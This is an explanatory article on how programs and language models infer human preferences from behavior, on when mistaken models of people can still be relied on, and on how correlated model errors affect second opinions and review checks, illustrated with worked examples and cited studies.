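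Complete logs record how many conversations took place and how many requests a model refused, but they seldom show what the user wanted. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. To estimate how often a model misreads intent, researchers could pick conversations at random and ask the users soon afterward what they had meant. That would work reasonably well for requests such as summaries and restaurant plans, but someone who hid a harmful purpose from the chatbot would probably hide it from the researchers too.

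## When a mistaken model of people can be trusted

A program can misunderstand what people want and still predict their behavior well enough to be useful. Whether people can safely rely on it depends on how it is wrong, as well as how often.

### A perfect prediction from a wrong explanation

Suppose a customer likes two delivery options, A and B, equally. The shop's order form preselects A, and out of inertia the customer leaves it selected 80% of the time. A program uses the noisy-rational formula, with β equal to 1, to infer what the customer prefers. It ignores inertia, so it looks for a difference in utility that would produce this behavior:

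utility of A − utility of B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

A shop's order form preselects A, and a customer who usually keeps the default chooses A 80% of the time. A program wrongly concludes that the customer prefers A. Its prediction that the customer will choose A 80% of the time is still exactly right, and further orders on the same form won't contradict it. If the shop changed the form to preselect B, the prediction would probably fail because the customer would usually keep B.

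| Preselected option | Predicted share choosing A | True share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 20% |

A shop can rely on this program to predict how many parcels to pack as long as the form stays the same, but not to decide how to redesign the form or whether to drop option B as unpopular.

The reason for inferring preferences is often to predict behavior under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past sales couldn't show directly what a cut would do. Economists estimated what car buyers wanted, then calculated how buyers would behave under other tax rates. If the economists had mistaken a habit for a preference, their forecast could have failed like the shop's.

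Inferred preferences can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

The shop could find its mistake by preselecting B for some customers. If the share choosing A fell from 80% to 20%, the formula would give a utility gap of 0 and a pull of ln 4 toward whichever option is preselected. The shop would still have to decide what that pull means, because customers would click the same way whether they were overlooking the other option or reasonably preferred not to think about parcels.

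### Opposite goals, same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a set of goals plus a "planner", meaning whatever turns the goals into actions, including all the person's biases. They then ask whether an observer who can already predict everything the person will do can work out the goals.

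Take Maya, who chooses tea over juice and juice over coffee. Here are two descriptions of her:

| | Value of tea | Value of juice | Value of coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3 | 2 | 1 | Takes the drink she values most |
| Anti-rational | −3 | −2 | −1 | Takes the drink she values least |

Both descriptions predict the same choice from every possible menu, so watching her order from more menus won't show which is right. But they differ on which drink a friend should bring her. The same problem arises for anyone, because reversing all of a person's goals and also reversing the planner leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

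The second description is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and adding two minus signs hardly makes a program longer. Other absurd descriptions are even simpler. In one, Maya is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. In another, she has no goals and just acts that way.

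A realistic description would probably be longer than these. It would have to include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic description would be longer, but they don't prove it. Still, the reversed description is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites.

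People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some *normative assumptions* that they didn't learn from observation alone, such as what counts as approximately rational behavior. A language model is also trained on many statements about what people want and regret. These seem to help it infer preferences, but speaking is also behavior, so taking people at their word requires another assumption.

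### Which assumptions to add

The usual assumption is that people are roughly rational. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could start from that assumption and learn a person's biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of agents moving around a grid toward rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also made random mistakes.

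The program had to infer the rewards from the agents' movements. The researchers then calculated how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on its inferences.

| How the program treated the agents' planning | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
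| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it with neither kind of help | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The version in that row had learned almost nothing useful about what the agent wanted, but it predicted behavior best. The researchers tested how well each version predicted agents' movements on new grids. For an agent that planned perfectly, this version was right 72% of the time, and no other version exceeded 64%.

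Learning the biases also reduced accuracy, because it required a neural network that could only approximate planning. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned versions. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning. But the exact calculation scored only 9% when the same agent made random mistakes, so it was better only when the agent planned as it assumed. The study also used only simulated agents, and real people's biases probably vary more from task to task.

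A bias can even make preferences easier to infer, but only if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent must decide whether to risk passing a hole to reach a reward. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimistic one heads for the larger reward, which reveals what it wants.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked when an observer could find this out. In their setup, a user repeatedly chooses between options that can succeed or fail, and the observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. To this user, it seems to work

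0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

or 70% of the time. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does work 70% of the time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching their choices.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. A user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. An observer who can interfere could therefore test for the bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user would give up on it, while a user with a strong confirmation bias would keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can be made as accurate as desired if the user is confident enough at the start. It doesn't work for every bias, since a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly would respond just as an unbiased user would. Few companies would want to make their product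 fail on purpose, although they could change a default for some customers.

Developers face a similar problem when they train chatbots on human ratings. They usually apply the noisy-rational formula with the same β for every rating. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β so that less reliable ratings count for less. This could help if developers can tell which ratings are less reliable, but that also requires assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training on ratings can produce useful behavior even though the ratings only partly reveal what the raters value.

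### How wrong the assumptions can be

No assumption about people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mistake in the assumption leads to only a small mistake in the inferred preferences. In the delivery example, the resulting mistake is small. If inertia made the customer keep the preselected option 55% of the time instead of 80%, the program would infer a utility gap of only ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

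In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are fairly optimistic about trusting a mistaken model of people. They prove that, for any set of observations of the kind they study, they can construct an imaginary person who is almost exactly like the assumed one but whose preferences the program gets badly wrong. However, this person has to depart from the model at precisely the actions the program happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

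Hong and colleagues prove that, under stronger conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The main condition is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it doesn't become more attractive again as that reward grows further. Many kinds of behavior meet this condition, but the paper includes a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

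The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer from their play where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one based on the recordings. The researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number.

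Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a program using the noisy-rational model can assume the wrong β and still rank a person's possible plans correctly. They also proved that a program that is wrong about how much the person discounts the future isn't guaranteed to infer the person's preferences exactly. They presumed that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct preferences.

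Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a model of people that is only slightly wrong might not be trustworthy. In the worst case, even the smallest error in the discount, which is how much less a person values later rewards, can lead to inferred preferences that are almost unrelated to the real ones.

A small error in a model of a person can mislead an observer when large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Suppose a plan brings a gain of 900 today and a loss of 1,000 tomorrow. To someone who values tomorrow at 90% of today, the plan is worth 0. To someone who values it at 91%, the plan is worth 900 − 910, or −10, so they avoid it. An observer who assumes 90% will think the gain and loss cancel, and will have to invent some other dislike to explain the choice. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in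 the discount would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two sets of preferences can be numerically close but rank a person's options in opposite orders. The two papers' results are still compatible, because Hong and colleagues show what happens under favorable conditions, while Skalse and Abate consider every mathematically possible preference, including many that nobody has. Ruling out implausible preferences might remove the worst cases, but only if it doesn't also rule out the person's real preferences.

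People who are still learning what they like are also difficult to model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that someone may settle on a favorite without revealing much about how they rank the other options. The researchers can guarantee a good estimate of the full ranking only with extra assumptions, such as noisy-rational choice.

### Whether users can see the errors coming

Suppose one program misreads 10 of every 100 customer messages, with no obvious pattern. Another misreads 20, all of them sarcastic. The second makes twice as many mistakes, but a manager who knows its weakness can read the sarcastic messages personally and leave the rest to the program. With the first program, the manager has to check every message or accept the ten mistakes.

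*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people form such expectations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task, such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

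For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, learning how a model did on one didn't change participants' estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When they did change their estimate, they could be badly wrong. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly tracked three soccer players' positions as they traded places. Participants became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong.

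The researchers then scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations, with 1 being a perfect match. They also varied how much a wrong answer mattered. At the lowest stakes, a user would rely on a model when at least 50% confident in it, and at the highest, the user would need to be 99% confident.

| | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
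| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the high-stakes scores are very close together, and each model's score is based on only 500 pairs of questions. The expectations also came from a small language model trained on the survey, not directly from people. The results are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4 lost its advantage at high stakes than that it did worse than the smaller models.

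MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that survey participants were good at judging whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but much worse at judging this for language models. Rambachan explains that models don't have the patterns of expertise that people do. He adds that users may get better at judging models with practice.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and users have had more than two years of practice since. The survey also had no questions about where a model would misjudge other people, which may be especially hard to guess. A user who had seen a model solve the Sally story would have little reason to expect it to fail when the flower was *on* the chest instead of in it.

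### Whether a second opinion helps

If users can't predict a model's errors, they could ask several models and go with the majority. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Five identical advisers would be right only 80% of the time, because they would always agree. Real advisers' mistakes probably overlap only partly. For example, suppose all five get the same 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes on the rest are unrelated. If each is right 80% of the time overall, the majority will be right about 89% of the time, and adding more advisers like them could not raise this above 90%.

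In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two large collections of results on multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

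Some of this agreement would occur even if nothing were wrong with the models. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people may agree on it too. If the answer key is mistaken, good models will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The study doesn't compare the models' agreement with people's, so it doesn't show whether five people would be a more diverse panel than five models.

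The newest evidence also suggests that models share weaknesses. In LeGris and colleagues' 2026 study, the same puzzles tended to be hard for different models. That doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers, and neither study tested judgments of people. But every reasoning model that de Haan and colleagues tested was wrong about the flower story, so a panel of those models would have been wrong too.

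A model used to check another can miss mistakes that both make. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others against its own answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own.

In one hiring simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, this figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were probably a poor fit, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But it shows that an applicant whom one model underrates may not get a fair second chance from another.

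### Whether humanlike errors are better

It might seem better for a model's mistakes to be humanlike. People spend their lives predicting each other, and the MIT account suggests that this practice helps them judge what others can do. Psychologists have studied many human errors and know when some of them get worse. A manager who knows that writers overestimate how clear their notices are can plan for a program that makes the same mistake.

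The opposite argument is that people are bad at noticing mistakes they would make themselves. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the person answers before seeing the model's answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on 4% of the questions and disagree on 32%, which the person can then check more closely. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will both be wrong on 20% of the questions and never disagree.

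Training could make this worse, because raters may reward the mistakes they share with a model.

Both arguments can be right, because predicting a kind of mistake is different from noticing one when it happens. Someone may know that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, and still not notice when they are doing it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases. People are also limited in how well they can predict each other, as the studies of relatives choosing medical treatment showed.

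Humanlike errors are easier to manage when there is a record to check them against, such as what customers did, because a company can measure a predictable error and correct for it. They are more dangerous when the only check is whether a person finds the answer convincing. The reverse is more likely for alien errors, which a reviewer may spot at once but be unable to predict.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. A direct test would have people review a model's judgments of others, some with humanlike errors and some with alien ones, and would measure how many of each kind they caught. It would also ask them to predict where the next errors would be.

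Sometimes people can catch a shared mistake by starting from the outcome and asking what would explain it. In Studdiford and Lupyan's problem about the soup and the stove, people often failed to predict that the soup would get colder, but when told that it had, they could usually work out that it was on the table. Similarly, after asking whether a notice is clear, a reviewer could ask what a customer who misunderstood it would probably think it meant.

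### Checks for each kind of error

The company that uses a language model to predict how customers will respond to a refund notice would need a different check for each kind of error:

| Possible error | Check that may miss it | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | Asking the writer whether the prediction seems right | Asking customers who haven't been told what the notice means |
| Brittle | Testing the model on last year's notices | Changing details of the new notice and seeing whether the prediction changes when it should |
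| Alien | Asking a similar model | Having people review a random sample of predictions |
| Missing human bias | Checking whether the model understands the notice | Comparing its predictions with what customers did |
| Wrong preference behind a correct prediction | Collecting more data under the same conditions | Changing the default for some customers, or asking them what they want |

Sample size matters when checking a model for errors unlike human ones. If reviewers check 100 random predictions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would pass this check about 5% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for refund notices, but not for a service that handles a million messages from people in distress.

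Brittle errors require the most retesting, because the company has to check again whenever it changes the notice or the developer updates the model. The company should also test people on the altered notices.

To find a human bias that the model lacks, the company needs cases in which the sensible response differs from the usual one. If 95% of customers respond sensibly to a notice, a model that predicts a sensible response from everyone will be right 95% of the time, so a score that high is little evidence that a model can predict the other 5%.

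Comparing predictions with what customers did can reveal several of these errors, so it is often a good place to start. But until it changed the form, the shop in the delivery example could have made that comparison every day for years without finding its mistake.
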